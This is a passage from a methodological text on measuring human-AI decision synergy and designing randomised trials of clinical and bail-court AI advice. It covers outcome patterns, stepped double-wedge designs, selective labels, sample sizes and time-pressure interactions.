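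In the ten files from the start, cases 1 to 5 are 111, case 6 is 100, cases 7 and 8 are 011, case 9 is 010 and case 10 is 000. (This treats the three scores as coming from one doctor, which a human, AI, human trial would make possible.)

The conditions for synergy follow from counting. Write Pr(101) for the share of cases with the pattern 101, and so on. The final decision is right in 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the AI's share from the final share cancels 011 and 111:

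gain over the AI = Pr(101) + Pr(001) − Pr(010) − Pr(110)

The person's first judgment is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, so the same subtraction gives:

gain over the person = Pr(011) + Pr(001) − Pr(100) − Pr(110)

Synergy means that both gains are positive. In the ten files, the gain over the AI is 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 case, and the gain over the person is 2 + 0 − 1 − 0 = +1 case. These match the scores of seven for the person and AI together, eight for the AI alone and six for the person alone.

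With a yes-or-no diagnosis, 001 and 110 arise only when someone abandons an answer that the AI shared. If nobody does this, synergy depends only on the cases where the person and the AI disagree. People must keep a right answer when the AI is wrong more often than they keep a wrong answer when it is right (101 exceeds 010). They must also switch to a right answer more often than to a wrong one (011 exceeds 100). Always siding with the partner who is more accurate overall can't produce synergy, because the result is only as accurate as that partner.

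Researchers use "over-reliance" for different sets of these patterns. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice, which in a yes-or-no task covers both 000 and 100. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only 100, because a person who already agreed with the AI may not have relied on it. In the knee study below, the first definition gives 103 cases and the second gives 21. A paper that reports an over-reliance rate should therefore state which patterns the rate includes.

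### Two clinical datasets worked through

Campagner and colleagues applied the patterns to seven clinical datasets. In all seven, the human judged first, then the AI, then the human again. In one, orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays with a real AI system. In another, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated one.

| Pattern | What happened | Spinal X-ray | Knee MRI |
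|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and the decision stayed wrong | 4 | 82 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 10 | 1 |
| 010 | The person kept a wrong answer against a right AI | 9 | 238 |
| 011 | The person switched to the AI's right answer | 38 | 46 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 5 | 21 |
| 101 | The person kept a right answer against a wrong AI | 45 | 202 |
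| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 16 | 11 |
| 111 | Both were right, and the decision stayed right | 161 | 947 |
| Total | | 288 | 1,548 |

In the spinal study, the gain over the AI is 45 + 10 − 9 − 16, or 30 readings out of 288. The gain over the orthopaedists is 38 + 10 − 5 − 16, or 27 readings. Accuracy was 0.88 with the AI, against 0.79 for the orthopaedists alone and 0.78 for the AI alone, so there was synergy. The gain came from the 97 readings on which the orthopaedists and the AI disagreed. The final decision was right on 83 of them.

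The orthopaedists also changed their answers in 26 readings where the AI's answer had matched theirs. Ten of these changes corrected a shared mistake and 16 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, for a net loss of six correct answers. Something other than the AI's answer must have prompted the changes, perhaps a second look at the image.

In the knee study, the radiologists scored 0.76 alone and 0.77 with the AI, which scored 0.80 by itself. Across 1,548 readings, the gain over the AI is 202 + 1 − 238 − 11 = −46 readings, and the gain over the radiologists alone is 46 + 1 − 21 − 11 = 15 readings. The radiologists overrode the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238. The final decision was right on 248 of the 507 disagreements, or 49%, which is about chance. Always siding with the AI would have given the right answer on 284.

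The spinal study's gain of nine or ten points is less certain than its size suggests. Campagner and colleagues describe seven orthopaedists and 12 images, which would make 84 readings, but their counts add up to 288. For the knee study, 12 radiologists and 120 lesions would make 1,440 readings, but the counts add up to 1,548. If the 288 spinal readings are spread evenly over the 12 images, each image accounts for 24. Better readings of two or three images could then explain the whole gain, and a different set of 12 images might not show it.

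### All seven datasets and the "dominance trap"

Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets and augmentation in all seven. The gains below are in percentage points, calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | AI system | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over AI | Gain over person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-ray | real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | +10.4 | +9.4 |
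| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | +7.3 | +3.4 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +4.3 | +1.6 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| Knee MRI | simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| Electrocardiograms | simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | −3.6 | +7.1 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | −5.6 | +4.9 |

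In all four datasets without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the people, and in all three with synergy it was less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI can prevent synergy because users come to rely on it too heavily and miss chances to correct its errors.

Their own counts fit that explanation poorly. In the four failures, people kept a wrong answer when the AI was right far more often than they gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong: 350 times versus 61 for small-bowel lesions, 238 versus 21 for the knee, 102 versus 12 for electrocardiograms and 649 versus 75 for bleeding risk. When their first judgment was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it at least 84% of the time in each dataset. If anything, they overruled the AI too readily. A more accurate AI will also be right in more of the disagreements, so someone who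 is equally stubborn with every AI will wrongly override a better one more often. That alone could produce the result, without any loss of vigilance.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by randomly assigning similar people to AI systems of different accuracy and giving them all the same cases. If stronger AI makes people less likely to correct its mistakes, people working with the better system should abandon their own right answers more often. If stubbornness is the cause, they should abandon right answers at about the same rate but wrongly override the AI more often.

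Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, which makes such experiments easier to run but the existing results harder to interpret. Synergy depends on whether the AI's errors are on cases that people get right, and researchers control which cases a simulated AI gets wrong. Both real systems produced synergy, but both were also less accurate than the people using them, and seven datasets are too few to tell whether it mattered that the systems were real or that they were less accurate.

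Synergy can also occur without good reliance. In the ulcerative colitis dataset, when people were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer 345 times and switched only 174 times. Synergy still occurred because people also kept 494 right answers when the AI was wrong. A study that measures only how well people follow good advice could miss this.

The same arithmetic works for an arm in which the AI answers last. The third digit then records whether the AI is right after reading the person's answer, so 010 means that the AI would have been right alone but switched to a wrong answer after reading the person's. The researcher also needs to run the AI on each case without the person's answer, preferably several times, because Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different diagnoses for the same file.

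### Scoring decisions without a single right answer

A trial usually ends in one decision, so the quality of that decision can stand in for the model's joint payoff. Researchers can then compare it with the scores of the person alone and the AI alone.

When the decision is a number, such as a valuation, the size of the error is more informative than whether the answer was right or wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, had people estimate house prices with advice from an AI that used tabulated data, and some of the possible gain came from a photograph that only the people could see. They distinguish between gains from relying on whichever partner is closer in each case and gains from a joint answer that is closer than either partner's own. Suppose a house sells for 300,000, the person says 280,000 and the AI says 330,000. Choosing the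 person's figure gives an error of 20,000, while settling on 305,000 gives an error of 5,000.

Many decisions have no right answer or number to compare with, so researchers have graders score them using a *rubric*, a list of what earns points. Everett and colleagues used a 19-point rubric for diagnosis. Two physicians graded each response without knowing whether it came from a clinician or the AI, or which study arm it belonged to. When their scores differed by more than two points, the physicians reconciled them. Only the final diagnosis had a preset answer, and the graders judged what was plausible or correct for everything else.

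The graders' agreement was 0.91 on the intraclass correlation coefficient, where 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses and none from the graders. This is high, but two physicians with similar training can agree and both be wrong. Reconciling scores before calculating agreement would also inflate the figure, so a study should report agreement from the original scores. Removing names may not blind the graders if they can recognize the AI's style.

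The meaning of "accuracy" also depends on the rubric. In this rubric, four of the 19 points are for the final diagnosis and next steps, and the other 15 are for a plausible list of diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the diagnoses were right. In the comparison of orders, scores were similar on the full rubric but differed on those four points. A researcher who cares about treatment decisions should name that part of the rubric as the outcome before seeing the results.

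Graders can also reward polish. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* included a consulting task chosen because the AI handled it badly. The correct answer was reached by 84% of consultants without AI, 71% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those who also received an overview of how to prompt it. Yet the average rating for coherence rose from 5.86 without AI to 6.90 with GPT-4 and 7.33 with GPT-4 and the overview. If the task had no correct answer to check, the ratings would have made the least accurate group look the best. Even a study of open-ended work, such as product concepts, should therefore include some claims that graders can verify.

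## Designing a randomised experiment

A hospital group can run a randomised experiment to find out whether its experts should diagnose before or after the AI. The researchers have to decide which arrangements to compare, what to assign at random, and how many patients and clinicians to include. Some of these decisions change what the trial estimates, even though they look like matters of convenience.

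### The arms

An arm is one of the arrangements under comparison. A full test of the predictions about order has five arms: the person alone, the AI alone, the person followed by the AI, the AI followed by the person, and parallel work. The difference in scores between the two sequences is the effect of order. The person-alone and AI-alone scores are the baselines for testing augmentation and synergy.

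The AI-alone arm needs no participants, because researchers can run the system on every case and record what it would have recommended, even when the clinician never sees the result. This score lets them check whether people with AI help do better than the AI alone. In the earlier face-matching studies discussed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI help never beat the AI's accuracy. To test parallel work, researchers can combine the AI's hidden answers with those of people who worked alone, using a rule chosen beforehand. The human-first sequence should have its own group, whose members know from the start that the AI will finish the case.

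A common shortcut is to skip random assignment and have everyone judge each case without the AI and then again with it. Wang and Baiocchi found this design in 21 of the 274 trials they reviewed. But a second look can change an answer by itself, as may have happened in the spinal X-ray study. A control group that reconsiders each case without AI would show how much of the change comes from the second look.

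### What to assign at random

Researchers can randomise by case, person, team or site. If they randomise by case, each doctor works with the AI on some files and without it on others, so differences in skill between doctors largely cancel out. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) assigned cases this way in a bail court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a printout with a risk score and a recommendation only when the case number ended in an even digit.

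Randomising AI advice by case is difficult because judges remember earlier cases, which can affect their later decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that a judge who sees a score on only half the cases may ignore it altogether to stay consistent. In its models, people follow a system more when they see its advice often, and less when it raises many alarms or makes many visible mistakes. If so, the share of cases with AI advice is part of the treatment, and a trial that provides it on 50% of cases does not show what would happen at 100%.

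Assigning individual people keeps each doctor in the same condition throughout. Assigning teams makes sense when several people produce one result, such as a valuation or a product concept. Assigning whole sites is necessary when colleagues affect one another. Doctors with the AI may tell the others what it suggests, causing *contamination*, in which people in one arm pick up the effects of another. Colleagues may also compete for resources. If the AI leads some doctors to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds will be left for the other doctors' patients. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 189 trials assigned people, 52 assigned decisions and only 11 assigned groups of decision-makers.

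An experiment can measure contamination by randomising both physicians and patients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, first randomised physicians at a Chinese hospital into two groups, then offered a chatbot to a random half of the first group's patients and to none of the second group's. If meeting chatbot users had changed physicians' habits, the first group's patients without access would have received different care from the second group's patients. Chen and colleagues found no such difference. However, only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so physicians in the first group met a user in roughly one visit in twelve. The result is therefore weak evidence about hospitals where most patients arrive with AI advice.

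### Parallel groups, crossover and blinding

In a parallel-group trial, each person stays in one arm throughout. In a crossover trial, each person goes through the arms in random order, with different cases in each. A crossover needs fewer people because it compares each person's decisions across arms, but it is vulnerable to *carryover*, an effect of earlier exposure to AI on later decisions, including decisions made without it. For example, a doctor who has spent a month with an AI that keeps suggesting a rare disease may go on considering that disease after the AI is gone. A break of a few weeks between arms, which is long enough to clear most drugs from the body, may not undo what she has learned.

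The order of the sessions can affect the results even when each participant works under only one condition. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment at the clothing company Gap Inc. that randomly assigned pairs of employees to a control or treatment condition. All the control pairs worked in the morning and all the treatment pairs in the afternoon. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but the time of day could still have caused a difference in their work, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

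Clinicians inevitably know whether they are looking at an AI's answer, but patients usually don't need to know. Keeping patients unaware makes the trial *single-blind* and ensures that the AI can affect their outcomes only through the clinician's decision. In a study of judges, for example, a defendant who is told by the judge that the computer rated him dangerous may behave differently for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues could not blind patients because the patients themselves consulted the chatbot. Those with access said they intended to follow medical advice less closely, which might affect their recovery whatever the physician prescribed.

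### Four effects instead of one

People get used to a tool, so "the effect of AI" can mean several things. Wang and Baiocchi separate the possibilities by asking whether a clinician has used the AI on all earlier decisions or on none, and whether she has it now. Write Y(past, now) for the average outcome at a given decision, with 1 for AI and 0 for no AI:

Global effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Immediate effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

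Habituation effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

Skilling effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

The global effect is the difference between having AI on every decision and never having it, which a hospital would want to know before adopting the system. The immediate effect is the effect of the AI the first time a clinician has it. The habituation effect is the difference that regular use makes while the AI remains available, and the skilling effect is the difference it makes once the AI is no longer available.

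Suppose that, after six months, doctors who have never used the AI get 60% of diagnoses right. Doctors using it for the first time get 70%, regular users get 66%, and regular users who have just lost access get 57%. The immediate effect is +10 points, the habituation effect −4, the global effect +6 and the skilling effect −3. A trial that reported only the global effect would miss both the decline in the AI's benefit with regular use and the loss of unaided skill.

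The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect, and researchers can use their signs to help choose a remedy. If the AI harms decisions at first but helps after practice, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training before anyone uses it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit then shrinks, doctors may be accepting its advice too readily or ignoring it out of irritation. Researchers can't tell which from the four numbers, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews.

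The global effect can change over time for reasons other than habit. If June's patients have simpler illnesses than January's, a doctor who first uses the AI in June will gain less from it than one who first used it in January. The change in the global effect since the first decision equals the change in the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, and only the habituation effect reflects repeated use.

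The same definitions apply to the order in which the doctor and the AI answer, with 1 standing for AI-first and 0 for human-first. The skilling effect is then the difference between doctors who switch to answering first after a long period of seeing the AI's answer first and doctors who have answered first throughout.

### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, some clinicians must start using the AI midway through the trial and others must stop. A standard stepped wedge trial has staggered starts. Wang and Baiocchi add staggered stops, a group that always has the AI and a group that never does, and call the result a *stepped double wedge*. The table shows this design over five periods. The shares come from applying their formula for the allocation that minimises the worst-case total error in the four estimates, and they add up to 101% because of rounding.

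| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – | – | 15% |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | 12% |
| Starts in period 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | AI | 10% |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | AI | AI | AI | 10% |
| Starts in period 4 | – | – | – | AI | AI | 11% |
| Starts in period 5 | – | – | – | – | AI | 12% |
| Stops in period 2 | AI | – | – | – | – | 7% |
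| Stops in period 3 | AI | AI | – | – | – | 7% |
| Stops in period 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | – | 8% |
| Stops in period 5 | AI | AI | AI | AI | – | 9% |

In period 3, clinicians who have not yet had the AI provide Y(0, 0), whether or not they will get it later. Those who start in period 3 provide Y(0, 1), those who stop in period 3 provide Y(1, 0), and those who have had it throughout provide Y(1, 1). The differences between the group averages give the four effects.

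The extra information leaves fewer clinicians for each estimate. With 100 clinicians, the skilling effect in period 3 depends on the seven who have just lost the AI. The global effect uses 83 of the 100 clinicians in period 2 but only 27 in period 5. If only the global effect matters, it is more efficient to assign each clinician to either always or never have the AI.

The design also assumes that clinicians do not influence one another and that the AI stays the same. Wang and Baiocchi point out that large language models can break the second assumption because they adapt to each user. In a hospital, the record system would have to store each clinician's schedule and track their progress through it.

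### Why assigning case by case can mislead

Assigning cases at random gives a biased estimate of the global effect when people adapt to the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases. Seeing its advice makes a new user agree with it 10 percentage points more often, and seeing it on every case for a long time adds another 20 points. If the extra agreement is equally likely whether the AI is right or wrong, each extra agreement swaps an answer that has a 20% chance of being right for one that has an 80% chance. Full deployment therefore raises accuracy by 0.6 × 30, or 18 percentage points.

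In a trial that shows the advice on a random half of cases, the doctor acquires only half the habit. Agreement rises by 10 + 10 points instead of 30, and the trial finds a gain of 12 points, a third too low. In general, for a long trial of this kind:

bias = −(1 − share of cases with AI) × (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × full strength of habit

Here that is −0.5 × 0.6 × 20, or −6 points. Wang and Baiocchi derive similar formulas for two other patterns. If doctors gradually learn when to trust the AI, the trial again understates its benefit. If they tire of its mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit, because they see fewer mistakes than they would in full use. All three formulas assume that using the AI leaves unaided decisions unchanged. If doctors also learn from the AI and their unaided decisions improve, the control scores rise and the measured gain shrinks further.

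Removing this bias can make the estimate less precise. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge needed at least about 175 decision-makers to have the smaller total error when habit added 20 points of agreement, and about 3,700 when habit added five. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. In a trial of that size, assigning case by case may estimate the global effect more accurately, as long as adaptation is modest. But case-by-case assignment offers no straightforward way to separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects.

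All 274 trials exposed at least one person to the AI more than once, but only 51 examined adaptation, meaning whether the AI's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the AI was removed. The count is approximate because an AI tool classified the trials and one person checked its work, correcting the entry on this question for 36 trials.

### When a decision hides the outcome

In some settings, the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. It affects diagnosis when only suspicious cases are biopsied, and acquisitions when a board turns down a deal. Vignettes with known answers may still have this problem, since the answers may exist only because an earlier doctor ordered the test.

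Randomisation solves part of the problem. In the Dane County trial, the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return. Release is an error if the person is rearrested. Bail is an error if the person would have stayed out of trouble without it, and nobody can observe that. The published counts are:

| | Cases | Released and rearrested | Released and not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
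| Judge alone | 943 | 211 (22.4%) | 494 (52.4%) |
| Judge with risk score | 948 | 202 (21.3%) | 503 (53.1%) |

Random assignment means that the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released is the same in both groups, apart from chance. This share consists of those the judge released, who are counted in the table, and those who needlessly got bail, who cannot be counted. The released part is 0.7 points larger with the score, so the part who needlessly got bail must be 0.7 points smaller. Wrongful releases also fell, by 1.1 points, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points after rounding. We can therefore estimate the difference in total error rates without knowing either group's rate. The standard error is about 3.7 points, so this difference is well within chance. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove the general result, which depends on single-blinding, in *Does AI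 help humans make better decisions?* Their analysis, which adjusts for the characteristics of each case, also finds no significant improvement.

### Judging an AI that never decided

The Dane County experiment had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, and in bail or medicine such an arm may be illegal or unethical. Researchers still know what the AI recommended in every case. When the judge made the decision the AI recommended, both were right or both were wrong. When the judge released someone for whom the AI recommended bail, the outcome shows which of them was right. But when the judge demanded bail and the AI recommended release, researchers cannot observe what the person would have done if released without bail.

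*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. When both kinds of error count equally and researchers use only one arm of the trial, the width of the range of possible differences between the AI and the judge is twice the share of such cases. In Dane County, 89 of the 943 cases that the judge decided alone (9.4%) were of this kind, so the range is about 19 percentage points wide. At one end, all 89 people would have stayed out of trouble and the AI was right about every one, while at the other, none would have and it was wrong about every one.

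Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using both arms and the details of each case. They find that the algorithm alone would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge. Because the method needs only the AI's recommendations, they also ran a general language model, Llama 3, on the same cases, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. A hospital could test a newer AI on an old trial's cases in the same way, but this would not show how clinicians would respond to the newer AI's advice.

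The range can also be too wide to show who makes fewer errors. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in Utah. In 52.7% of the cases without the score, the judge demanded cash bail although the algorithm recommended release. These cases could have made the algorithm's error rate up to 52.7 percentage points lower or higher than the judge's. In another 5.0%, the judge released someone against the algorithm's recommendation, and 17.4% of those people were rearrested. These cases would have made the algorithm's error rate a net 3.3 points higher. Overall, its error rate could have been anywhere from 49 points lower than the judge's to 56 points higher.

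For Utah, Imai and colleagues rely on a stronger assumption. The judges worked from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officer's account of the arrest. If nothing else systematically influenced the decisions, the researchers can use the outcomes of released defendants to estimate those of similar defendants who got bail, and so obtain a single estimate instead of a range. A physician who examines the patient, however, sees far more than the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range when the decision-maker may have information that the algorithm lacks. For most bedside decisions, researchers can justify only a range, unless they can follow up patients whichever decision was made.

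### How many patients and clinicians

Suppose treatment fails in 2.0% of patients and the researchers hope that AI will reduce this to 1.5%. They want an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (the trial's *power*) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. If each patient counts as independent, the standard formula is:

patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

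The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The steps are:

1. (1.96 + 0.842)² = 7.85
2. 0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.034375
3. (0.020 − 0.015)² = 0.000025
4. 7.85 × 0.034375 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 10,800 patients per arm

If the trial assigns clinicians, which is a form of *cluster randomisation*, this number is too small. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information. The intraclass correlation, which measured agreement between graders earlier, here measures how alike one clinician's patients are. A value of 0.01 means that 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between clinicians. The required number grows by the *design effect*:

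design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 90 patients per clinician, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89. Multiplying 10,800 by 1.89 gives about 20,400 patients, or 227 clinicians, per arm. A trial planned without accounting for the correlation of 0.01 would have about half the patients it needs.

Adding patients per clinician soon stops helping. With 180 patients per clinician, the trial still needs 168 clinicians and about 30,100 patients per arm. The number of clinicians cannot fall below 10,800 × 0.01, or 108 per arm, however many patients each one sees, so a hospital group with 60 suitable clinicians cannot run this trial as planned.

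Accuracy on vignettes is much easier to study. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 answers per arm. With 28 cases per doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises to about 830 answers per arm, from 30 doctors. This helps explain why 206 of the 274 trials took place in laboratories or used vignettes. But answers to the same case also resemble one another, so having 30 doctors can't make up for using only five cases.

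Low use of the AI further increases the number of patients a trial needs. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, offering a chatbot reduced the chance of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, but only 17% of patients used it. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the effect among users was 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points. A hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot needs the smaller figure. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the share who use the AI, so a trial with 50% use needs about four times as many patients as one with full use, and a trial with 17% use needs about 35 times as many. Testing whether time pressure changes the effect usually requires an even larger trial.

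### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing the plan before seeing the results, as Chen and colleagues did. It matters especially here because these trials produce so many results to choose from. A double wedge with five periods yields four effects in each of the last four periods, or 16 estimates. If the AI had no effect of any kind, tests at the 5% level would still produce 0.8 false findings on average. The plan should therefore specify one effect, at one time, as the main result. It should also specify the AI version, the outcome, the rule for combining answers in parallel work and how the analysis will handle people who never open the tool.

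Some faults still become visible only once data arrive.

| Fault | How it shows in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The second look, not the AI, changes answers | People revise answers that the AI agreed with | Add a group that reconsiders without AI |
| All of one arm works at a different time | The arms never share a session or date | Run every arm in every session |
| Carryover in a crossover | Unaided scores differ between people who had the AI first and people who had it second | Use parallel groups, or estimate the skilling effect |
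| Contamination between colleagues | Unaided clinicians drift towards the AI's answers at mixed sites but not at sites without AI | Assign whole sites |
| Adaptation in a trial that assigns cases | The gap between aided and unaided cases changes as people see more advice | Assign people, or use a stepped double wedge |
| Selective labels | Outcomes are missing mostly after one kind of decision | Follow up every case, or report differences and ranges |
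| The analysis ignores clustering | The margin of error grows sharply when researchers analyse averages per clinician | Apply the design effect and recruit more clinicians |
| Few people use the AI | Logs show unopened advice | Report the effect of the offer, and plan for low use |
| The AI changes during the trial | Its score on a fixed set of test cases jumps | Freeze the version, or analyse each version separately |

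## Testing whether time pressure, ambiguity and expertise change the effect

A trial comparing doctors who answer before the AI with doctors who answer after it gives an average effect for the conditions in which the hospital ran it. Suppose answering first raises the share of correct diagnoses by 5 percentage points. The emergency department will want to know whether it would see the same gain with less time for each patient. Comparing departments won't show whether time changes the effect, because emergency departments differ from others in several ways at once. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency medicine, lists time pressure, poor access to information and a larger number of decisions as reasons emergency staff often rely on rules of thumb.

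Researchers can separate these influences by randomising the moderator itself. For example, they can set a time limit for a random half of the doctors, or add a conflicting test result to a random half of the files. They can't randomly assign experience or temperament, so they have to measure those. They should do so before anyone sees the AI, because working with an AI that keeps making mistakes may change how a doctor answers a questionnaire. They can then randomise the order separately among experienced and inexperienced doctors, so that both groups work in both orders. The result would show whether the effect of order differs between the groups, but not whether experience causes the difference, since the experienced doctors may also be older or work in other specialties.

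### What an interaction costs

The quantity to estimate is the *interaction*, the difference between the AI's effect in one condition and its effect in the other:

interaction = gain from AI under time pressure − gain from AI without it

Suppose AI raises accuracy from 60% to 65% when doctors have plenty of time and from 50% to 65% when they are rushed. The gains are 5 and 15 points. The main effect is their average, 10 points, and the interaction is their difference, also 10 points.

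The size of an interaction can depend on whether the scale is absolute or relative. If an AI halves the error rate in both conditions, from 40% to 20% under time pressure and from 20% to 10% without it, the interaction is 10 percentage points on the absolute scale and zero on the relative scale. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data.

Take *N* answers, split equally between the four combinations of AI and time pressure, and write σ for the standard deviation of a single answer. The average of each combination has a variance of 4σ²/N. Each gain is a difference between two such averages, so its variance is 8σ²/N. This gives:

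standard error of the interaction (one gain minus the other) = √(16σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

standard error of the main effect (half the sum of the gains) = ½ × 4σ/√N = 2σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Because halving a standard error takes four times the sample, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect with the same power takes four times as many answers, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. In the earlier example, detecting a rise from 60% to 70% took about 700 answers in total, before allowing for clustering. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 2,800 answers, and one of 5 points about 11,200. Even if an AI adds 12.5 points under pressure and 7.5 without it, the interaction is only 5 points.

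A moderator that eliminates the effect is easier to detect than one that only weakens it. If the gain is 10 points in one condition and 0 in the other, the interaction is 10 points and the main effect is 5, so a sample large enough to detect the main effect is also large enough to detect the interaction.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) shows how much less precise the estimate of an interaction can be. The study varied both AI advice and the stakes. In one of its regressions, the standard error is 0.024 for the effect of AI advice at one level of stakes and 0.034 for the interaction. The ratio is 1.4, as the formulas predict, because the effect at one level uses only half the participants. The estimated interaction was −0.034, no larger in size than its standard error, so we cannot tell from these data whether higher stakes changed the effect of the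 advice.

### A ten-second timer in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred before the countdown ran out, but the experts could still answer after it did. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

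| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Experts with AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Gain from AI | 1.81 | 3.06 |

The interaction is 3.06 − 1.81, or 1.25 points in favour of the AI under pressure, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Rosbach and colleagues nevertheless write that the AI reduced the harm from time pressure. The timer made estimates significantly worse when the experts worked alone (p = 0.045, one-tailed) but not when they had the AI. However, a significant effect in one condition and a non-significant effect in the other don't establish that the two effects differ, which only the interaction tests.

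Rosbach and colleagues' test may also have been weaker than the design allowed. The degrees of freedom they report match an analysis that treats each expert's four averages as if they came from four different people. If they used that analysis, it left in the differences in skill between experts that the design should have removed.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases of automation bias. They scored an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the timer and 19 without it. The average error was 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without. They take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the standard error of the difference is about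 6 points, because there are few cases and their errors vary widely, so the 8-point gap could easily be chance.

The clearest effect was on reliance, which they measured as follows:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 40% has a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the timer to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Some of this rise could be noise, because an expert who ignores the AI but happens to say 30% in one round and 40% in the next also scores 0.5. If the timer makes people's estimates less consistent, the score can rise without anyone paying more attention to the AI. A group that made both rounds of estimates without AI would show how much of the rise comes from inconsistency.

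*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, concluded that time pressure appeared to weaken confirmation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice because it matches one's own mistake. For each extra point between the AI's prediction and the expert's first estimate, the final estimate lay 0.65 points further from the AI's prediction without the timer and 0.56 points further with it. But someone who always gives the AI a weight of *w* ends up at 1 − *w* of the original distance, whatever the AI recommends. The drop from 0.65 to 0.56 could therefore simply mean that the experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure. To rule out a fixed weight as the explanation for the slope, Rosbach and colleagues compare advice close to the expert's view with advice far from it, but they do not do this separately for the two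 time conditions.

### Less time to look or less time to review

A single time limit for the whole task restricts both the time to examine the case and the time to consider the AI's answer, and these restrictions may have opposite effects. A doctor who gets only a glance at a scan forms a weak opinion and has more reason to follow the AI. But if the doctor studies the scan at length and then has only seconds to consider the AI's answer, they may keep their original diagnosis.

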